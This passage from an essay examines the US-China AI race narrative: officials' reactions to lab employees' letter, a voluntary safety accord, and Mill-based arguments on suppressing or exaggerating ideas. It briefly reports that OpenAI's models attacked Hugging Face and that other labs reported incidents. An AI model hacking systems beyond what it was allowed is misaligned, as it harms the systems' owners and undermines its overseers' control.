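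The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and several co-founders of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. Mowshowitz admired the letter's wording. It avoided "pause" and "slowdown" and asked only for preparations, so that people who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign.

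Much of that care was lost within hours. CNN's report (Gold, 2026) was headlined *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and its first sentence described staff urging the government to slow AI down. Anyone who saw only the headline would have judged a proposal that the signatories had deliberately avoided making.

In September, Amodei and the heads of the other big labs went further and backed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Comparing senior officials' statements before and after gives a rough idea of whether any of this influenced them.

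David Sacks told Bloomberg that he wanted America "to win this AI race" (*Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*, 2025). In June 2026 he was still warning that overregulation could make America lose it, according to Fox Business (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He took a friendlier tone when he told Amodei that the companies needed nobody's permission to slow down. But he also said that China was very unlikely to join an agreement, according to Townhall (*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026), and he opposed new rules as firmly as ever.

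Scott Bessent's position shifted a little more. On 8 September, six weeks after the letter, he warned that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won. The Straits Times thought he was addressing Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. By 3 October he was criticising AI "alarmism" but conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The letter may not have caused this shift. Bessent had already worried in May that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system, and he was unhappy when Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an order on testing, as Mint reported in *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

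Trump hardly changed his position. On 13 September he allowed that "we could put guardrails" but said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Otago Daily Times' *'Very negative forces' raising concerns over AI*. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) noted that he gave no details of any rules. On 29 September, when the heads of the leading labs were in Washington for lunch with him, he promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the contest with China had no second place. He hadn't wanted to do much with China even on safety, because America was leading. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) has the full remarks.

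These replies show that the calls failed because Trump rejected the executives' warning that the danger was large. He answered that it was imaginary and that the lead was real.

Policy changed that day, although the language didn't. Trump and six companies signed an accord saying that developers of the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord has no legal force, but it allows that the measures might one day become law, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism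 and police yourselves." This gives some support to people who would add safety measures without challenging the narrative.

The letter and the September calls can't have caused the talks between America and China, because Baeza Garcia (2026) reported the planned talks in *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* a week before the letter appeared. The accord's passage on hacking suggests another cause. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face the week before the letter, and Anthropic and Meta had since reported incidents of their own. These incidents probably alarmed officials more than any argument did, and they also prompted some of the arguments. The executives' calls may have helped turn that alarm into a list of measures, since the executives had asked for similar ones.

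Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) pointed out that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws. The prospects have since improved, for reasons that have little to do with either appeal. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* says big Democratic victories in the November elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still expects a difficult fight, partly because Trump regards AI as critical to global competition. Four months is also a short trial, given that three years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the vote in the House.

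### Who delivers the message

Speakers are more convincing when they seem to argue against their own interests. In experiments on the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", Adam Berinsky found in 2017 that a denial worked best when it came from a Republican politician. Executives who ask for limits on their own industry should be more convincing for the same reason.

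They mostly haven't, because their critics have attributed a selfish motive to them. JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" for AI companies to beg for regulation, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle newer companies. It adds that METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October politicians had come to see AI leaders as a serious liability.

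The suspicion predates the September essay. In October 2025, Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. But a rule could also help the company that proposes it even if the company is sincere, and listeners can't observe sincerity.

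People can see when a company gives something up. TechRadar complained in September that none of the companies had named a model it would delay. OpenAI then held back a release because of its researchers' safety concerns, and in November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate suggests that the delay gains very little time, so it is more useful as evidence of good faith than as a safety measure.

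Critics of the race are also accused of helping Beijing. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project has made this accusation against Bernie Sanders, and Trump has made it against opponents of data centres. Chinese state media make the charge easy to believe by publishing arguments similar to the critics' own. On 14 September the Global Times published Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, in which a Fudan University scholar warned that a "winner-takes-all approach" would push safety aside. Two weeks later *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, argued that race talk can make acceleration look rational to everyone. Much of the essay resembles the arguments of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and of Arbel and Tokson.

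Beijing has obvious reasons to like this argument, since China could catch up more easily if America slowed down. Chen's experts also object to any governance that would preserve the American lead, and none of them proposes that China slow down. In the same month, China's minister of state security called AI the main battleground of technological competition, so Chinese officials reject talk of a race in articles for foreigners while using similar language themselves.

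Agreement is still poor evidence of influence. The two Cambridge researchers were making their case in 2017, before most of the Chinese articles existed, and the Global Times attacked Amodei's plan for slowing down because he also wanted to keep chips from China. Even during the Cold War, the nuclear freeze movement survived an accusation of foreign influence. In the autumn of 1982, Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. The FBI investigated and reported that Soviet agents had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. The House passed a freeze resolution a few weeks after that report became public.

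Critics can make the charge less plausible by making the same demands of both countries, saying who funds them, and criticising China's chip programme or military AI in terms the Global Times would never print. Doing so probably wouldn't have stopped Sanders's opponents from attacking him for appearing with two Chinese scientists, but it would have given the senators and staff who were listening a reason to doubt the accusation.

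The table compares the methods, with a judgement of how well each suits a contested belief held by officials.

| Method | Evidence | Likely fit with the race narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | No backfire on 52 issues; a correlation of 0.14 for real-world claims | Good for specific claims about China; weak against the judgement that America must win |
| Offering another account | A correlation of 0.55, against 0.25 for fact-checks | Better than denial alone, if the new account also explains China's actions |
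| Warning in advance | About 5% better recognition on YouTube; effects fade | Too late for the main story; useful before the next scare |
| Briefing officials | A 10-point rise in adoption among Brazilian mayors, for a cheap policy | Promising but slow; needs repetition and independent voices |
| Removing accounts | Misinformation fell after Twitter's 2021 removals, by an unknown amount | Poor, because the main speakers hold office or run companies |
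| State blocking | China's Instagram block sent users to VPNs and banned sites | Very poor |
| Mass campaign for a mutual halt | The freeze won votes and probably helped start talks; no freeze followed | Fair; it doesn't require anyone to deny the rivalry |
| Warnings that nobody can win | Nuclear winter changed leaders' words; arsenals grew until 1986 | Fair with people who accept the risk; weak with Trump so far |
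| Contacts between rival scientists | Evangelista links them to Soviet decisions on missile defence and testing | Good if leaders are willing to listen, perhaps more so in Beijing |
| Appeals by AI companies | A voluntary accord but no new laws by early December 2026 | Mixed; costly delays are more convincing than essays |

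## What may rightly be done to stop an idea

A method can work without being right to use. A well-told lie might prevent an AI race, and an honest rebuttal might fail to. An argument for suppressing the race narrative, or any other idea, needs at least four premises:

1. The idea causes grave harm.
2. Suppressing it would reduce the harm.
3. No milder means would do.
4. The people suppressing it can judge which ideas are harmful.

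The first premise is plausible but conditional, because belief in a race does the most harm when both governments would rather hold back. The second is weak, because nobody can easily silence presidents and chief executives. The third is doubtful, because open rebuttal can slowly persuade some people. Philosophers have argued most about the fourth.

The argument works only if all four are true. Someone who is 70% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 24% sure that all four are true. Those odds might justify leaving a line out of a talk, which loses almost nothing, but not banning a book.

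Even if all four premises are true, they leave out the harm that silencing an idea does to the people who would have heard it.

### Mill's arguments

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic account of the harm of suppressing opinions. Mill thought that silencing an opinion robs everyone, and most of all those who disagree with it. His arguments cover opinions that are true, false or partly true.

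If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. Anyone who silences it claims to be infallible, because they decide the question for others without letting them hear the other side. Mill answered the objection that governments also collect taxes and fight wars on fallible judgements by distinguishing acting on a belief from preventing anyone from refuting it. We can reasonably act on a belief because others have been free to attack it and have failed.

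Critics of the race narrative can therefore campaign against an American crash programme without being certain that China has none. But if they silenced the people who say China is racing, they would lose one of the best ways to find out if they were wrong. Someone who had treated the question as settled in 2024 would have missed Z.AI's project on self-improving AI and the growth of China's chip programme.

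Whether the arms race narrative is harmful depends partly on whether it is true. If China were about to gain a decisive lead, alarm in Washington could be very useful. This makes it hard to avoid the question of truth, as some people would, by saying that the narrative is harmful either way. Mill also wrote that the usefulness of an opinion "is itself matter of opinion", which people need open debate to settle. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the narrative as an information hazard, because they have to judge its effects without a full public debate about them.

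Mill's second argument, about opinions that are partly true, fits the race narrative best. Suppressing the whole narrative would hide its well-supported parts, such as China's national push on chips, along with the doubtful ones. The same argument counts against race advocates who describe what the winner would gain but leave out the danger of losing control of the AI.

Even if the opinion is false, Mill wanted people to hear it from someone who believes it. Otherwise they hold the true view as a "dead dogma" and give it up at the first challenge. An official who has only heard that there is no race might change their mind after reading about Z.AI's plans. One who knows the best argument that there is a race, and what a state programme would look like, could see that a single company's plans don't settle whether there is one.

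A common objection to free discussion is that truth often loses. Frederick Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, finds little evidence for the poet John Milton's claim that truth wins in a free and open encounter. Mill's case depends instead on people being able to correct their errors as long as discussion stays open. He thought persecution usually succeeded, and that true ideas survived mainly because someone rediscovered them "in the course of ages".

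AI is a hard case for Mill because, if a race ended with nobody in control of the winning system, people could not correct the mistake by discussing it afterwards, and they don't have ages to wait. This is the best argument for making an exception to his rule. But a country might also never recover from silencing a true warning about a rival. The risk of irreversible harm makes correct judgement more important without making anyone better at judging.

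### Whether a policy recommendation can be incitement

Mill made one exception. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. In a note on whether it is ever right to kill a tyrant, he set a stricter test for punishing someone who urged a particular killing. The state could punish the speaker only if someone then acted and the speech had probably helped to cause it.

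The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for an AGI programme has some features of incitement. It addressed people with the power to act, it named specific measures, and the harm its critics fear is far worse than a riot. But Congress can hold hearings, listen to objections and vote no, which a mob outside a house is unlikely to do. The harm is also several steps removed from the speech. Congress would have to fund the programme, China would have to respond, and somebody would have to lose control of an AI. A law that punished the speech before all that happened could also punish advice about almost any dangerous subject, including war and nuclear power, while a law that waited would come too late to help.

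A closer case would be an adviser who tells a president that a Chinese laboratory is hours from superintelligence and urges a strike on it. There would be hardly any time for a reply. But a president needs frank advice in a crisis, so having a second adviser in the room would be better than threatening the first with prison.

Mill's exception could apply to opponents of the race sooner than to its supporters. Someone who tells a furious crowd outside an AI company that the people inside are about to kill everyone is much like the speaker outside the corn dealer's house.

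### Withholding information for the hearer's own good

In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a gentler kind of control, which he called "epistemic paternalism". It means interfering with what people can find out, without their consent, so that they end up with more accurate beliefs. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) explains his main example, the American courtroom, where judges keep some relevant evidence from jurors because they expect jurors to give it too much weight. Goldman judged such practices by whether they lead people to true beliefs.

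A courtroom is a poor comparison for keeping the race narrative from officials. Judges follow published rules, lawyers for both sides can dispute a decision, and a higher court can review it. An analyst who decides what a minister should hear about China is subject to none of these checks. The aims also differ. Pritchard notes that the rules of evidence mainly benefit defendants, but they do so by making jurors more accurate. People who want to keep the race narrative quiet mostly want to prevent a catastrophe, and some would hide it even if it were true.

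An analyst might leave China's spending plan for data centres and networks out of a briefing because officials would mistake it for an AGI programme. The officials might then have a more accurate view of China's interest in AGI. But *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* warns that one piece of evidence can bear on several questions, so hiding it to correct one belief may distort another. Without the plan, officials could badly misjudge how many chips China will need. The analyst would do better to include it and explain what the money is for.

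Pritchard also argues that knowledge may be worth promoting, not only true belief. Knowledge is tied to the facts, so it may have practical value that a lucky true belief lacks. If an official is right about China only because someone hid the awkward evidence, that belief won't last, which was Mill's worry about dead dogmas.

Experts can also be too sure that other people can't cope with the truth. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. AI safety advocates who expect officials to remember only that AI is powerful make a similar untested prediction.

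### Secret rebuttal

In *Conspiracy Theories*, the Harvard law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) proposed that governments rebut some ideas in secret. They were writing about false and harmful theories, such as the claim that American officials had arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government could ban such theories, tax people who spread them, answer them itself, hire credible outsiders to answer them, or informally encourage outsiders to help. Their main proposal, called "cognitive infiltration", combined the last three. Officials or their allies would join the groups that produce conspiracy theories, online or in person, and raise doubts. They could do this openly, as State Department staff had done on radical Islamist websites, anonymously, or under false names.

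The proposal was meant to solve a real problem, which is that believers often hear only from each other and treat official denials as part of the plot. A public denial can also make a theory look important to people who would otherwise have ignored it. As a partial answer to this second problem, Sunstein and Vermeule suggested rebutting many theories, so that no single rebuttal would stand out.

In *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, Coady (2018) objects that officials would be conspiring to persuade people that officials don't conspire. He also thinks that the anonymous version appears to break American rules against covert propaganda. His main historical example is COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that infiltrated and tried to discredit civil rights and anti-war groups, and tried to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. The public learned of it only because activists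 burgled an FBI office.

Coady makes the proposal sound firmer than it was. He quotes Sunstein and Vermeule as writing that officials "should" take part anonymously, but their article says "would" and is describing one option. They admitted that exposure could entrench the theory. But they called both the open and the secret versions useful, and they dealt with the danger of abuse mainly by assuming a well-motivated government, which COINTELPRO gives good reason not to assume. Sunstein seems to have become more cautious since. The 2008 working paper of *Conspiracy Theories* called infiltration "the best response", the 2009 article called it "potentially promising", and by 2014, Coady reports, Sunstein was presenting it as one of several possible responses.

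Sunstein and Vermeule's proposal does not cover the race narrative. They limited it to conspiracy theories that are demonstrably false and excluded those whose truth is undetermined. Most of the race narrative isn't a conspiracy theory, and nobody has disproved the part that comes closest, the claim that Beijing is hiding an AGI project.

A private group could still copy the method, for example by running anonymous accounts that pose as China hawks with second thoughts. Build American AI used a similar tactic on the other side when it made undisclosed payments to influencers. Sunstein and Vermeule noted that once a group discovers infiltrators, it may suspect every member who raises a sincere doubt. Exposure would also badly hurt critics of the race, because their opponents already accuse them of serving Beijing. One exposed campaign would make that accusation believable even against critics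 who had nothing to do with it.

### Whether critics may exaggerate

A critic who speaks openly can still be tempted to say "there is no race" with more confidence than the evidence supports, because it would be useful if people believed it.

Some philosophers would allow this. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects this view, and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, thinks science journalism shows how weak it is. John's argument is also easier to make for climate change than for AI. Climate scientists agree on the main conclusion, so a simplified message at least leads people towards something well established,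 whereas experts on China and AI have no such agreement.

The evidence on trust is mixed. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises public trust while openness about bad news lowers it. The paper doesn't recommend lying, and argues instead for teaching people that science is fallible. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that people lose trust when they suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good. Both can be true, because hiding bad news doesn't lower trust until people suspect it.

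RAND's coordination game shows how tempting a lie can be. In the version with the larger risk, America does better by accelerating if the chance that China will accelerate is above one third. Suppose a critic thinks the chance is 40% and that China will decide regardless of what America does. Officials will accelerate if the critic tells them 40%, but hold back if the critic tells them 20%. The table gives the average payoffs, using the true figure of 40%.

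| What the critic tells officials | America's payoff | China's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, so America accelerates | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 20%, so America holds back | 4.0 | 5.6 | 9.6 |

The best argument for telling the lie is that it makes the two countries much better off in total. But China gets all the gain, and America ends up slightly worse off. An American official who found out could fairly say that the critic had deceived the government for China's benefit.

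The official would also stop believing the critic. Suppose the true chance later falls to 10% and the critic says so. The official accelerates anyway, and America's average payoff is 4.8 instead of 5.5. That loss is more than three times America's loss from the original lie. An honest critic could report the 40% and argue for talks or inspections that might lower it, or argue that officials should give some weight to harm outside America.

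Outright lies are probably less common than titles that claim more than the text does. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by Arbel and Tokson, accepts in its text that America might sustain a lead. A more accurate title would have been longer and less memorable. Mill counted suppressing facts and misrepresenting the other side among the gravest offences in debate, though he wanted public opinion, not the law, to deal with them.

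He also worried about people who hide what they think and try to reach their conclusions from "premises which they have internally renounced". Some safety advocates risk this when they present testing rules as a way to beat China while privately thinking that the race is a fiction. They can avoid it by speaking conditionally. Someone who doesn't want a race can still honestly say, "If you want to win, you still need a model that obeys you."

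### Strategic silence

Journalists already leave some things out for the public good. Donovan and boyd call this strategic silence in *Stop the Presses?*, which studies coverage of suicide and white violence, where carelessness can do harm. They don't want the press to stop reporting. According to Seenthis' *Context collapses and strategic silences*, they want people who can amplify a voice or event to weigh the costs and benefits against wider social values, including "enabling an informed public".

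American newspapers had a similar argument about the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s. AAIHS's *The Black Press and the Ku Klux Klan* quotes the writer Chandler Owen, who thought the Klan "shrivels and dies in the light". Others blamed big headlines for its growth. The *Courier*, a Black newspaper, complained that a paper's front-page coverage drowned out the criticism on its editorial page. The historian Felix Harcourt, in WNYC Studios' *Media and Klan History*, says that some in the Black press favoured "dignified silence", meaning no publicity, while others wanted an active campaign against the Klan.

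The *Courier*'s complaint applies well to AI. If a newspaper ran a careful essay against the race metaphor on the same day as a front-page story about who is winning, the essay would probably influence readers less than the headline.

Silence about the facts is harder to defend. Readers lose little if a newspaper leaves out how someone killed themselves, but a great deal if it leaves out that a commission has asked Congress to fund an AGI programme, because they might want to vote against the programme. The argument for strategic silence is a good reason to change headlines and to stop reprinting slogans that contain no news, but a poor reason to ignore what a government plans to do.

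### Who decides

All of these measures depend on someone's judgement, and everyone in a position to decide has an interest in the outcome. Companies and governments obviously do, but so do safety organisations, because they depend on a small number of funders and many of their staff have spent years arguing that AI is dangerous. These interests are a reason not to let any of these groups settle the matter in private, although they don't make the groups wrong about the narrative.

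One useful test of a measure is whether it would still work if everyone knew about it. Rules of evidence and published guidelines on reporting suicide pass this test. Anonymous infiltration and useful exaggeration fail it, because they work only on people who don't know what is happening. The test is too strict for technical secrets, whose details have to stay hidden, but the rule for deciding what to hide can still be public.

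### A researcher who leaves an argument unpublished

Suppose a researcher works out how a country with a small lead in AI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Publishing the method could persuade a government to race, or frighten its rival into attacking first. The best argument for withholding it is that doing so doesn't stop anyone else from speaking, and nobody has a right to read other people's drafts.

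The best argument for publishing is that the idea may be wrong. A submarine officer might quickly spot the flaw, and without that correction the researcher may keep giving bad advice. If the idea is right, the threatened country needs to know about it to protect itself, and a safer deterrent might calm both sides.

The researcher may stay silent. If the argument is a detailed method, they probably should, after showing it to a few people who could find mistakes. The case for silence is much weaker for the general claim that a lead could be decisive, which Aschenbrenner has already published. A researcher who privately finds the argument convincing may leave it unmentioned, but should not tell a committee that no such argument exists.

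### A funder who drops a hawkish author

A foundation that thinks an AI arms race could kill everyone has no duty to pay someone to promote one. The person it turns down keeps every legal right to speak and can look for funding elsewhere, and the foundation can spend the money on work it thinks is true.

On the other side, Mill thought that people "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread." In a field with few funders, losing one can end a career, and it also warns other researchers. The economist Glenn Loury describes how groups punish members who break with the shared view, as happened to Communists and their sympathisers in America in the early Cold War. Younger researchers who see a colleague lose a grant may stop reporting evidence that China is racing, and the foundation would then be slow to learn of it.

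A foundation can reasonably stop paying for advocacy it disagrees with, if it says so openly and gives the author time to find other support. It should not end a research grant because of its conclusion, and it should never press other funders or employers to follow. Cutting off money would also leave the most influential advocates unaffected. Mill observed that people "whose bread is already secured" have little to fear from public disapproval. Aschenbrenner has his own investment fund, so the people a foundation can hurt are mostly junior advocates whom few officials have heard of.

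### An editor who declines an advocacy piece

Declining an essay that repeats the case for winning the race is ordinary editorial judgement. Editors turn down most of what they receive, and the essay may add nothing for readers who have heard the same case from the president. Strategic silence, the practice of not amplifying an idea, gives the editor a further reason to decline. The author can still publish the essay elsewhere the same day.

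If many editors made the same choice, readers would know the argument for racing only from its critics' summaries, which Mill considered inadequate. An editor might also reject a piece because it is persuasive, which is a much worse reason than dullness.

The editor may decline a weak essay for the race, as long as essays against it must meet the same standard. An editor who would have printed an equally weak essay against the race is using quality as an excuse. A campaign group's newsletter can be more partisan than a journal that presents itself as an open forum, because the newsletter's readers expect it to take a side. If the author is a senior official announcing a policy, the editor should report the policy even if the journal doesn't print the essay.

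### A government that restricts the narrative

The best argument for a legal restriction is that only a government can bind everyone. Private restraint fails if one person refuses, and a race could do irreversible harm before the critics win the debate. Even a famous defence of free speech allows for urgency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What's the Harm?* quotes the American judge Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence", provided there is time for discussion to work.

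But critics have had time to reply to the idea since 2017, and have done so. Mill would have rejected the restriction even if nearly everyone supported it, because he thought the best government had no more right to silence opinion than the worst. American law is also far from allowing it. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has let governments punish advocacy only when it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A speech in favour of an AGI programme does not meet that test.

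A government with the power to restrict talk about an AI race would also choose which side to restrict, so people who want a law against the race narrative can expect their opponents to enforce it. The US government would probably restrict critics of the race. Trump already treats opposition to AI as a conspiracy, and an official who agreed with him could describe a call for a slowdown as the harmful idea. In China, the security minister already lists political rumours among AI's dangers.

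Governments have better options, such as answering the narrative openly, publishing what they know about the other country's programmes, and requiring paid political posts to name their sponsors. They can also keep their own technical secrets. None of these measures stops a citizen from saying that America must win or that it should stop trying.
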